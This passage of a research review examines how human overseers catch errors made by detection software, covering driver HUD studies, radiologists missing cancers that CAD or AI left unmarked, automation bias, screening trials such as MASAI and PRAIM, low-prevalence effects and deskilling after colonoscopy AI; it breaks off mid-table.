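De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard had usable eye-tracking records for 38 of the 42 missed events. In 33 of those 38 events, the driver had looked at the object for at least a tenth of a second. The researchers count these misses as inattentional blindness, although they wouldn't meet the stricter definition because the drivers knew what to watch for. Twenty-nine of the 33 involved the brake light. Overall, drivers missed 32 of the 192 brake lights, 10 of the 192 wooden targets and none of the 192 mannequins. This surprised the researchers, who had expected drivers to miss more at the edge of their view.

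A simpler explanation for many of these cases is that the drivers may have been looking at the text the whole time. The text appeared in front of the leading car, so a driver reading it was also facing the brake light. An eye tracker records the direction of gaze, which can't distinguish reading a message that appears three metres away from looking at a light 150 metres beyond it.

The brake light was also the only target with a short time limit. It stayed on for two seconds, less time than it took to read a one-line message (2.4 seconds) or a three-line message (7.3 seconds). The mannequin and the wooden target remained in place until the car passed them. The experiment shows that drivers can fail to respond to a warning light directly in front of them while they read. Because the time limits differed, it doesn't show that the centre of the view is more dangerous than the edge.

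The messages had nothing to do with driving, so the losses came from reading them and perhaps from text cluttering the view of the car ahead. A display that marked hazards might do better because its graphics would be relevant to the task, or worse because drivers would have a reason to rely on it.

### Cars that show what they have detected

Some cars with driver assistance have a dashboard screen that shows the vehicles and people the car has detected. In principle, the driver can catch errors by comparing the screen with the road. But to catch a missed pedestrian, the driver must notice the pedestrian, look down to check the screen, and still have time to brake. The results with the highway-in-the-sky display suggest that an engrossing screen could make drivers less likely to notice the pedestrian. The effect may be weaker in cars, though, because pilots steered by that display, while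 a driver may only glance at a dashboard.

None of the driving experiments described here tested this kind of screen in a production car, or counted how often a person supervising a partly automated car caught a hazard the car had missed. Vezzani, Strada and Bottino (2026), in *A Review of Automotive AR-HUD Interfaces Across Driver Roles*, cover 117 studies of augmented-reality HUDs but leave out commercial systems, because manufacturers disclose too little about how these systems work. They also criticise the field for relying too much on virtual environments.

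According to Vezzani and colleagues, few mass-produced cars have displays that fix graphics precisely to objects outside, and current displays rarely cover more than 20 degrees of the driver's view. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb could be unmarked because the car hasn't detected them or because they are outside the area the display covers. In either case, drivers would be wrong to treat a missing mark as a sign of safety.

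The closest evidence on supervisors is Goodge's 2025 thesis, *Investigating the effects of augmented reality cues during non-driving related tasks*, which studies drivers of automated cars who do something else while remaining ready to take over. Across six studies, participants responded to hazards or predicted what would happen next on the road, often while doing an unrelated task in augmented reality. Putting the task at eye level didn't give drivers the advantage that designers expect from a HUD. Eye-catching cues that showed where a hazard was did improve distracted drivers' awareness, but a car can only give these cues for hazards it has detected.

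Goodge concludes that "eyes on the road" isn't a wholly appropriate measure of attention when a display is drawn over the road. A car that checked only where its driver was looking could wrongly classify someone reading a message on the windscreen as an attentive supervisor.

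## How readers decide when the system misses a cancer

Unlike most drivers who miss an unmarked pedestrian, a radiologist reading a mammogram has time to notice a faint density, think about it and dismiss it because the software didn't mark it. Radiologists who read with software miss many more of the cancers it failed to mark than those who read without it. It is harder to establish how many of these additional misses come from a decision to dismiss something the reader noticed.

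### Cancers without a mark

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British film readers 60 sets of mammograms, half from women with cancer. The readers used a CAD tool they knew from an earlier trial, and it printed its marks on a paper copy of the films. The researchers had picked cases so that the software missed 20 of the 30 cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on the other nine. Nobody told the readers that the tool would do so much worse than in the earlier trial.

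The readers recalled so few of the missed cancers that the researchers wondered whether anyone could have seen them. To find out, the researchers recruited 19 other readers to read the same films without the software.

| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cancers with a correct mark | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
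| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy women with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six senior readers then reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was. Based on their reviews, the researchers classed six of the cancers as probably invisible on the films. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it, though this comparison includes only five cancers.

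The researchers couldn't randomise the two groups, because they planned the second only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The first row of the table suggests that the groups may have differed in other ways too, because the group with CAD recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, and a correct mark shouldn't make anyone worse at finding a cancer. That difference could be chance. But if the group with CAD was more reluctant to recall women, by the amount the first row implies, that alone would lower recalls of the nine unmarked cancers from 46% to about 31%. The missing marks would then account for less than half of the drop in recalls.

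The readers with CAD also recalled fewer healthy women whose films had no marks (6% compared with 12%). If we leave out the invisible cancers, d′ for the unmarked cases differed little (1.11 with CAD and 1.28 without it), but the criterion was higher with CAD (1.00 compared with 0.54). The readers with CAD therefore seem to have been less willing to recall women, rather than less able to tell cancers from healthy tissue. However, their hits were lower by about two fifths and their false alarms by half, which is also roughly what we would expect if they had stopped after searching a little over half of each unmarked case.

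Alberdi and colleagues considered whether readers had cut their search short when they saw a printout without marks, or had noticed something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. The earlier trial, in which 50 readers read 180 cases both with and without CAD, provided some evidence of reassurance. Readers who were unsure about a healthy woman's case when reading it without CAD tended to move towards the correct decision with it. But a healthy case that looks doubtful on one reading will often look less doubtful on another, even without CAD.

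Recall rates can also include cases where the reader was responding to something other than the cancer. None of the 20 readers with CAD recalled either of two cancers, but of the 19 readers without it, six recalled one and four recalled the other. The senior readers had expected hardly anyone to recall them. Something else in the images may have worried those who did. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) compared the places that readers had marked on diagrams in their reports from the earlier trial with the actual locations of the cancers. For the 45 less obvious cancers, about 13.5% of recalls were based on some other feature, both with CAD and without it.

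They also found that readers were less likely to draw a cancer on the diagram when the software had left it unmarked. This suggests that readers noticed these cancers less often. But they only had to draw what they thought needed further investigation, so a reader who saw the cancer and dismissed it might have drawn nothing.

### What a missing mark tells the reader

A missing mark should sometimes reassure readers, and the system's error rates determine how much. Suppose a reader notices a density and puts the chance of cancer at 50%, and the system leaves 10% of cancers and 80% of benign densities unmarked. Out of 200 such densities, 100 are cancers, 10 of them unmarked, and 100 are benign, 80 of them unmarked. Cancers therefore make up 10 of the 90 unmarked densities, so the reader should lower the estimate to about 11%.

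The same calculation works for any starting estimate if we use odds. A missing mark multiplies the odds of cancer by 10%/80%, or one eighth, so even odds become one to eight.

Whether the lower estimate should change the decision depends on how much risk the reader will accept. A reader who recalls every woman with more than a 5% chance of cancer should still recall a woman whose estimate falls from 50% to 11% because a mark is missing. For this reader, a missing mark should change the decision only if the first estimate was between 5% and about 30%. If the reader doesn't recall the woman in the 50% example, the reader has either given the missing mark too much weight or started with a lower estimate.

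For this calculation, the reader also needs to know how often the system leaves cancers unmarked. The readers in the 2004 experiment had learned this from the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases included one or two cancers and six to 11 healthy cases without any marks. At most a quarter of the unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases, or a third, were cancers. A habit that had worked reasonably well could now mislead readers, and they had little chance to find out because nobody told them which decisions were wrong.

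Some readers didn't notice any change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, five said the marks had been more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

### A small change in gaze

Unlike Alberdi and colleagues, Taib and colleagues tracked their readers' eyes in the experiment that found a fall in median sensitivity from 71% to 39% on cancers the AI had missed. The ten readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The AI marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It also put false marks on 14 healthy cases and left the other six unmarked. The full paper appeared in Radiology in July 2026.

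On the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" and that readers' search had contracted. But the difference is only about 6%. As a rough test, suppose every fixation has the same independent chance of revealing the cancer. If readers find 71% of cancers with the original number of fixations, they should find about 69% with 6% fewer. The number of fixations would have to fall by about 60% to reduce detection to 39%.

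This calculation assumes that readers lose fixations at random, which the averages can't confirm. The difference is less than one fixation in a 25-second reading. If the lost fixation was often the one that would have landed on the cancer, this small reduction could do great harm. A false mark elsewhere in the breast could have this effect by drawing the eyes away from the cancer without changing the total number of fixations. But readers could instead have looked at every cancer for as long as before and skipped only healthy tissue.

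The averages also leave out much of what the readers' eyes were doing. The recorded fixations lasted about 0.56 seconds each and occurred 0.47 times per second, so they take up only a quarter of the reading time, whereas people's eyes normally spend most of their time at rest between jumps. AuntMinnie describes the measurement as maintained gaze over specific areas of the image, so it may not include every pause. To find out how many misses were search errors, we would need to know for each missed cancer whether the reader's eyes reached it and how long they stayed. Gommers and colleagues at least separated time on the lesions from time on the rest of the breast.

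Accounts of the study also disagree about which cases had shorter fixations with AI (0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56 without it). AuntMinnie says they were the cancers the AI missed, and Pesapane says readers dwelled less on cases with cancer. The researchers' own abstract says they were the healthy cases with false marks. A passage from the paper, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), also describes a "quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. The abstract and the passage are closer to the data, so the shorter fixations probably had nothing to do with the missed cancers.

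According to the passages Hall quotes, readers' gaze changed only in cases where the AI was wrong. This makes it less likely that their gaze changed just because they were seeing the films a second time. But the study included only six healthy cases without marks, so it could easily have missed a change in those.

The results for healthy women with false marks suggest that AI also affected readers' judgment. Readers wrongly recalled a median of 79% of these women without AI and 61% with it, even though the software had marked something suspicious in every case. AuntMinnie shows one example with three marks, two with suspicion scores of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers recalled this woman without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured readers about tissue they had found worrying on their own.

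So readers became less willing to recall both healthy women and women whose cancers the AI had missed. In signal detection theory, the fall from 79% to 61% corresponds to raising the criterion by about half a standard deviation. The same change would lower sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%, which is well over half of the observed loss. This estimate is rough because it uses medians from two different groups of cases, but it shows that a general reluctance to recall could account for much of the result, even without any change in gaze.

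### Findings that readers had already noticed

The clearest way to isolate judgment is to study what people decide about something they have already reported seeing. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017), people without radiology training searched mammograms into which the experimenters had pasted a cancerous or benign mass. Participants first reported whether a mass was present and, if they said yes, whether it was cancerous. A red box representing CAD sometimes surrounded the mass and sometimes appeared elsewhere.

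In one experiment, participants who had reported a mass correctly identified it as cancer 74% of the time when there was no box, but 60% of the time when the box was somewhere else. In another, the figures were 81% and 72%. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people assumed any cancer would be inside the box, so they took a mass outside it to be benign.

Part of this has a simpler explanation. Participants didn't have to say where the mass was, so some may have mistaken harmless tissue inside the box for a mass, overlooked the real one and then guessed. In the first experiment, participants reported a mass in about 46% of healthy images with a box, so this could have happened often. In the second, they did so in only 11%, so misplaced reports would have made little difference. The second experiment is therefore better evidence that a mark in one place can change how people judge something they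 have seen in another. But the researchers' statistical test combined both experiments, so the second might not be convincing alone.

Doctors in training show a similar gap between recognising a finding and acting on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents assigned breast images to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks, and separately recommended what to do next. Some saw a wrong risk estimate from a language model. Even when residents chose the correct category, they changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. The reverse, a wrong category with the right recommendation, occurred in only 4.3%. Residents who classified the finding correctly had evidently taken in enough of the image, so their error came in deciding what to do next.

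Radiologists can also change their minds after finishing their own reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI suggestions. The experimenters secretly shifted 30% of the suggested categories by one step. When the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion before deciding, they followed it in 36% of cases. When they saw it only after their own reading, they replaced a correct rating with the wrong one in 34%. A suggestion seen afterward can't have shortened the initial search, so the similar rates give little sign that seeing the advice first did extra harm by disrupting the search. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the 36% includes cases in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category anyway, but if anything this overstates the effect of seeing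 the advice first.

These experiments show that a system can change people's judgment, but most of them used wrong advice rather than missing marks. A suggested category applies to the whole case and gives the reader something definite to agree with, so wrong advice may influence judgment more strongly than a missing mark does.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they had changed a category after seeing the AI's output. They said about equally often that it had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than their first judgment, or that they had some other or unclear reason. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. People can't always tell why they changed their minds, but the first answer suggests that they sometimes do so because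 they have seen something new.

### Which readers lose most

The trial with 50 readers found no significant average effect of CAD on sensitivity or specificity. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial to find out whether gains for some readers had cancelled out losses for others. Using only the readings made without CAD, they measured each reader's ability as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it. Then they estimated how the chance of a recall changed with CAD for each combination of ability and difficulty.

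CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less able readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, or about 32 more recalls in 1,980 readings. It lowered the sensitivity of the six most able readers by 14.5 points on the 15 harder cancers, or about 13 fewer recalls in 90 readings. The software had detected most of the easier cancers, but earlier work by the same researchers found that it had missed most of the harder ones. The most able readers therefore seem to have lost the most sensitivity on the cancers where their own judgment was most important.

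This could happen even if CAD influenced all readers equally, because a weaker reader who would have missed a hard cancer anyway does no worse when the software misses it too.

The finding is less secure than its confidence intervals suggest. The 95% interval for the larger effect runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points, but the researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where CAD seemed to help or harm. They also identified the most able readers by their results without CAD. Some of those readers were probably lucky in that session and would have done worse in another. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this problem unimportant because readers' overall ability and their sensitivity were not significantly correlated, but with only 50 readers, that isn't very reassuring. Their 2008 analysis of individual lesions had avoided the problem by calculating ability from both sessions, and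 it also found that correct marks helped less accurate readers most.

Other studies seem to show the opposite, that experienced readers are better protected. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so for 82% and 46%.

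These gaps combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones, because Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, not reading with and without advice. As *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from 2026, points out, the system was simulated, so the figures don't show how often such errors occur in a clinic. The difference between experience groups is more informative, because all the groups saw the same suggestions.

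Experience made an even larger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI falsely marked a harmless feature, the share of scans rated as completely normal fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each group had only 30 such readings.

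Both of these results concern wrong output that readers could check against the image. An experienced reader can look at a marked artery and recognise it as harmless. When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, the reader has no mark to check and must either find the cancer unaided or hold on to a suspicion without the AI's support. Taib's experienced readers fit this pattern. They handled false marks well but lost 32 points of sensitivity on cancers the AI missed. Ability and experience aren't the same thing, so Povyakalo's best readers weren't necessarily the most senior.

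Readers cannot reliably judge from their own confidence how much they are relying on the AI. Aubreville found that pathologists with more experience and more faith in their own ability relied on it less, but also that people relied on it more when they felt more confident about a decision they had made with its help. A pathologist's certainty may therefore come partly from the AI.

### Team accuracy and catch rate

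A hospital that tests an AI usually wants to know whether people and software together find more cancers than people alone. For oversight, we also need to know the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the overseer detects. This rate can fall even when people and software together find more cancers.

In Drew's laboratory search task, people found 97% of marked targets and 56% of unmarked ones, compared with 81% of all targets without software. These rates give the 61% break-even point mentioned earlier. If m is the share of targets that the software marks, people using it find

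0.97m + 0.56(1 − m)

of all targets. Each marked target improves their chances by 16 percentage points compared with working alone, and each unmarked one reduces them by 25. The gains outweigh the losses when

0.16m > 0.25(1 − m), or m > 0.25/(0.16 + 0.25) = 61%.

The table assumes that these rates stay the same however good the software is.

| Share of targets the software marks | Targets found with software | Catch rate | System misses that get past the overseer, per 1,000 targets | The same, if the overseer worked unaided |
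| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 76.5% | 56% | 220 | 95 |
| 61% | 81.0% | 56% | 172 | 74 |
| 75% | 86.8% | 56% | 110 | 48 |
| 90% | 92.9% | 56% | 44 | 19 |

Software that marks 90% of the targets is clearly worth having. With it, people miss 71 targets in 1,000, including 27 that it marked, compared with 190 without it. But they miss 44 of the 100 targets that the software misses, and they would miss only 19 of those if they searched the same images unaided. A test that measures only overall accuracy would show the improvement but not that the overseer had become a weaker check on the system.

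The same method gives a lower break-even point for *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, in which people interpreted radiographs before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would improve average accuracy if it was right more than 26% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points when it was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, so their threshold would be 42%. Almost any usable AI would pass this test, even though it made people worse on every type of case where they needed to correct it.

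Real systems also differ from this simple model in the kinds of targets they miss. The 81% applies to unmarked targets only if they are no harder to find than the others. In the 2004 experiment, readers without CAD recalled 90% of the cancers that the software marked correctly but only 46% of those it left unmarked. A catch rate of 40% could therefore be a serious loss for cancers that unaided readers catch 90% of the time, but nearly as good as unaided reading for those they catch 46% of the time. To interpret the rate, researchers have to measure how well unaided readers find the same targets that the system missed.

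According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors adjust their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. They also want to avoid adding marks, because reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. If the software missed fewer cancers, the combined accuracy of reader and software would improve, but that wouldn't by itself make readers better at catching the cancers it still misses.

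It might even make them worse, if people search less carefully for things they rarely find. In a separate experiment, Kunar and colleagues had people search for one particular cancer with CAD available. When half of the images contained the cancer, people missed 2% of the cancers without a box. When only one image in 50 contained it, they missed 26%. Another group, who searched for equally rare cancers without CAD, missed 10%.

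Greater caution can't explain these misses, because the people with CAD didn't make fewer false alarms. They took an average of 0.67 seconds to pass a healthy image without a box, while the other group took 0.93 seconds to pass a healthy image. The CAD group had much more practice, which could have made them faster, but they may also have stopped looking sooner when no box appeared.

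## Results in screening programmes and skill after long use

Breast screening programmes have used marking software since the late 1990s, long enough for researchers to check their records for the losses found in the experiments. The software could affect readers differently in ordinary practice, since they have years to get used to it.

### Older software in American clinics

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

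Seven of 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado introduced computer-aided detection between 1998 and 2002. Beforehand, their radiologists recalled 80.4% of women with cancer and correctly passed 90.2% of women without it. Afterwards the figures were 84.0% and 87.2%. Biopsies rose by a fifth, but the radiologists still found about 4.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. The recall and pass rates give a d′ of 2.15 before and 2.13 after, so the radiologists seem to have become more willing to recall women but no better at telling who had cancer.

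This is the opposite of the reluctance British readers showed in the experiments. The usual procedure may explain the difference. If radiologists first read the mammogram unaided and never withdraw a recall because a mark is missing, the software can only add recalls. However, only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer, so the gain in sensitivity could be due to chance. Overall accuracy across all 43 facilities was lower with CAD, after adjustment for differences between patients and radiologists.

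A larger analysis, summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which used computer-aided detection (CAD). Specificity at those 25 fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity didn't change.

From 2003 to 2009, 271 American radiologists read about 496,000 digital mammograms with CAD and 130,000 without it. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

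Among these radiologists, 107 worked both with and without CAD. They caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, a statistically significant difference. This is the closest match in routine practice to the loss in the experiments, but it has other possible explanations. The 107 read only 12% of their mammograms without CAD, and they may have used CAD more for difficult cases. The records also don't show which cancers the software marked, so we can't tell whether it had missed the extra cancers too.

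### Programmes that also sort the cases

The best modern evidence comes from a Swedish randomised trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

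*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers the radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round.

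| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists who had the AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. This strong result makes it unlikely that the AI does more harm than good when a programme uses it this way.

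The result for interval cancers is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20%, so they could conclude that the AI group's result was not unacceptably worse, but not that it was better.

Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from cancers that probably wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5% in the AI group. The radiologists in this group found 76 more cancers than those in the control group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been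 78.4%. Finding the extra cancers early may help these women, but some of the cancers might never have done any harm. Results from the next screening round should help show how many of them the control group's radiologists would have found then anyway.

The German study PRAIM was larger but not randomised. It included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites, and the radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software tagged 57% of examinations "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert with the suspicious region marked, but only if the radiologist had first judged the examination unsuspicious.

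Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it. These figures are adjusted for the radiologists' habit of choosing the AI viewer for "normal" cases. The raw recall rates were 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without it, so the conclusion that AI didn't increase recalls depends on the adjustment. The results held up when the researchers tested the adjustment in several ways, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed it.

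The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these, and 204 of the women had cancer, 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. The researchers say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some of them.

Both programmes therefore test several changes at once. In MASAI, the AI's score determined how many people read an examination, and its marks showed them where to look. In PRAIM, a tag showed radiologists which cases the AI had rated unlikely to contain cancer, and most cases had no mark. If marks made readers worse at finding unmarked cancers, better sorting or a well-timed alert could easily have offset the loss.

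A screening programme can benefit from AI even when radiologists don't see its output as they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which the AI read each mammogram separately and could send a case to the radiologists' joint discussion. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists alone. To measure how the AI's marks affect readers, a programme would have to sort cases in the same way for all readers and show the marks to only half of them.

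### Cancers that the AI rated low

The catch rate in a screening programme is the share of cancers rated low by the AI that radiologists found anyway. Those the radiologists missed may turn up later as interval cancers, so the number of interval cancers among low-rated examinations is the closest we have to a count of the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

In the Norwegian data reported in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the older of two versions of an AI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. If the same percentages applied to MASAI's control group, about 34 of the 262 cancers found at screening and about 51 of the 93 interval cancers would have scored lower. The radiologists, who had no AI, would have caught roughly 34 of these 85 lower-scoring cancers,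 or 40%.

If working with AI cut this rate to 20%, the radiologists would miss 17 more cancers. That loss could go unnoticed because the AI group found 76 more cancers in total.

An interval cancer isn't always a miss, however, because it may have grown after the examination or been invisible at the time. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, report that radiologists reviewing the screening mammograms from 119 Swiss cases found no sign of cancer in 82. If the same share of the 51 interval cancers in the example had been visible as in the Swiss cases (31%), the radiologists would have caught 34 of 50 visible cancers, or 68%. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret unless somebody has reviewed the earlier images.

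Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is reviewing the interval cancers in this way. The team will also run the AI on the control group's examinations and compare how radiologists did on low-risk and high-risk cases. Lång says this will test whether AI reduces false alarms in low-risk cases and misses in high-risk ones. The same data could show whether AI increases misses in low-risk cases, which is the more important question for oversight. But those cases had one reader in the AI group and two in the control group, so the researchers would need to account for the missing second reader before attributing any extra misses to the AI's influence.

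PRAIM already offers a partial answer, because the researchers report what happened to the examinations that the AI considered normal.

| Examinations the AI rated "normal" | Read with AI | Read without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent for joint discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists with the AI found cancer in these examinations 55% as often as those without it. Chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The laboratory results predict a gap in this direction. But radiologists with the AI sent as many of the "normal" cases for discussion as the other group did and recalled slightly more of the women, so the table gives no sign that they simply accepted the "normal" label without checking.

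The two sets of examinations may also have differed. The researchers grouped the examinations by the viewer in which radiologists submitted their reports. The AI viewer lacked some features that help with suspicious cases, so a radiologist who noticed something odd in a "normal" case may have switched to the other viewer before reporting it. That would have moved cancers out of the AI viewer's group and into the other. The total number of cancers in each group will not be known until the interval cancers have been counted.

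With AI, radiologists found about one cancer in every 7,700 examinations tagged "normal". The researchers calculated that if the programme had passed all of these without a human reader, it would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a "normal" examination and 30 seconds on one without a tag or alert. Spending less time on "normal" examinations may be sensible, since they are usually easy, but it may also be why radiologists found so few cancers in them.

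### When targets are rare

Targets are far more common in most laboratory experiments than in real screening. Half of the women in Gommers's eye-tracking study had cancer, as did two thirds of those in Taib and colleagues' experiment. People tend to miss rare targets, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites an experiment by Wolfe and others in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in 100 did.

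Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an American hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing anything unusual. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, knowing they were in a study.

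The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six, so the cancers were visible. The images had CAD marks in both settings, so the marks evidently didn't prevent the higher miss rate in the clinic.

False alarms were also lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%. Greater reluctance to report cancer would explain part of the loss. If radiologists had only raised their criterion enough to bring false alarms down to 20%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers, rather than the 30% they did miss. The rest could come from ending the search too soon, but with only 50 cases of each kind the estimate is rough. The clinic also differed from the laboratory in ways other than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues couldn't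 avoid this, because a clinic in which half of the patients had cancer would have revealed the experiment.

Wolfe's example of 0.4% prevalence comes from his editorial on Gommers's eye-tracking study. According to Diagnostic Imaging, he called the AI's benefit "modest" and wanted researchers to test the software on a screening population with few cancers. At 0.4% prevalence, 1,000 examinations include four cancers. Software would have to set aside 992 examinations, none with cancer, to give radiologists the same mix of cases as in the experiment.

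Cancers that the AI misses are rarer still. If it fails to mark one cancer in ten, a radiologist will encounter such a cancer about once in 2,500 examinations. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, radiologists encountered one in 14 of 60 examinations. A radiologist who rarely has to correct the software has little reason to expect an error in the next case and little chance to practise finding one.

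It isn't clear which way including many cancers biases the experiments. Unaided readers also miss more cancers when cancer is rare, so working with AI may reduce their detection less. But in the experiment by Kunar and colleagues, CAD reduced detection of unmarked cancers more when these were rare. If that holds for radiologists, experiments with many cancers underestimate the loss.

AuntMinnie reports that Wolfe sees more promise in using AI to sort cases. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in 0.62% of the women overall, in 1.4% of the examinations that the AI didn't classify as normal, and in 0.017% (about one in 5,800) of those it did. Sorting therefore makes the low-prevalence effect somewhat weaker in the group with most of the cancers, and probably stronger in the examinations classified as normal, which include the cancers the AI missed.

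### When the software is switched off

Long use could also weaken an overseer's ability to work without the software. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where the usual measure is the share of patients in whom an endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI, comparing only procedures in which the AI was off. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it, across 1,443 procedures. If about half of those procedures took place in each period, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

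The fall is large enough to matter for patients, but the study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. The endoscopists were also still using AI for other patients, so they may have lost some of their skill or just searched less carefully because they were used to having help. A clinic could deal with less careful searching much more easily than with lost skill.

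*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen endoscopists in Norway performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the procedures in which an endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
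| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
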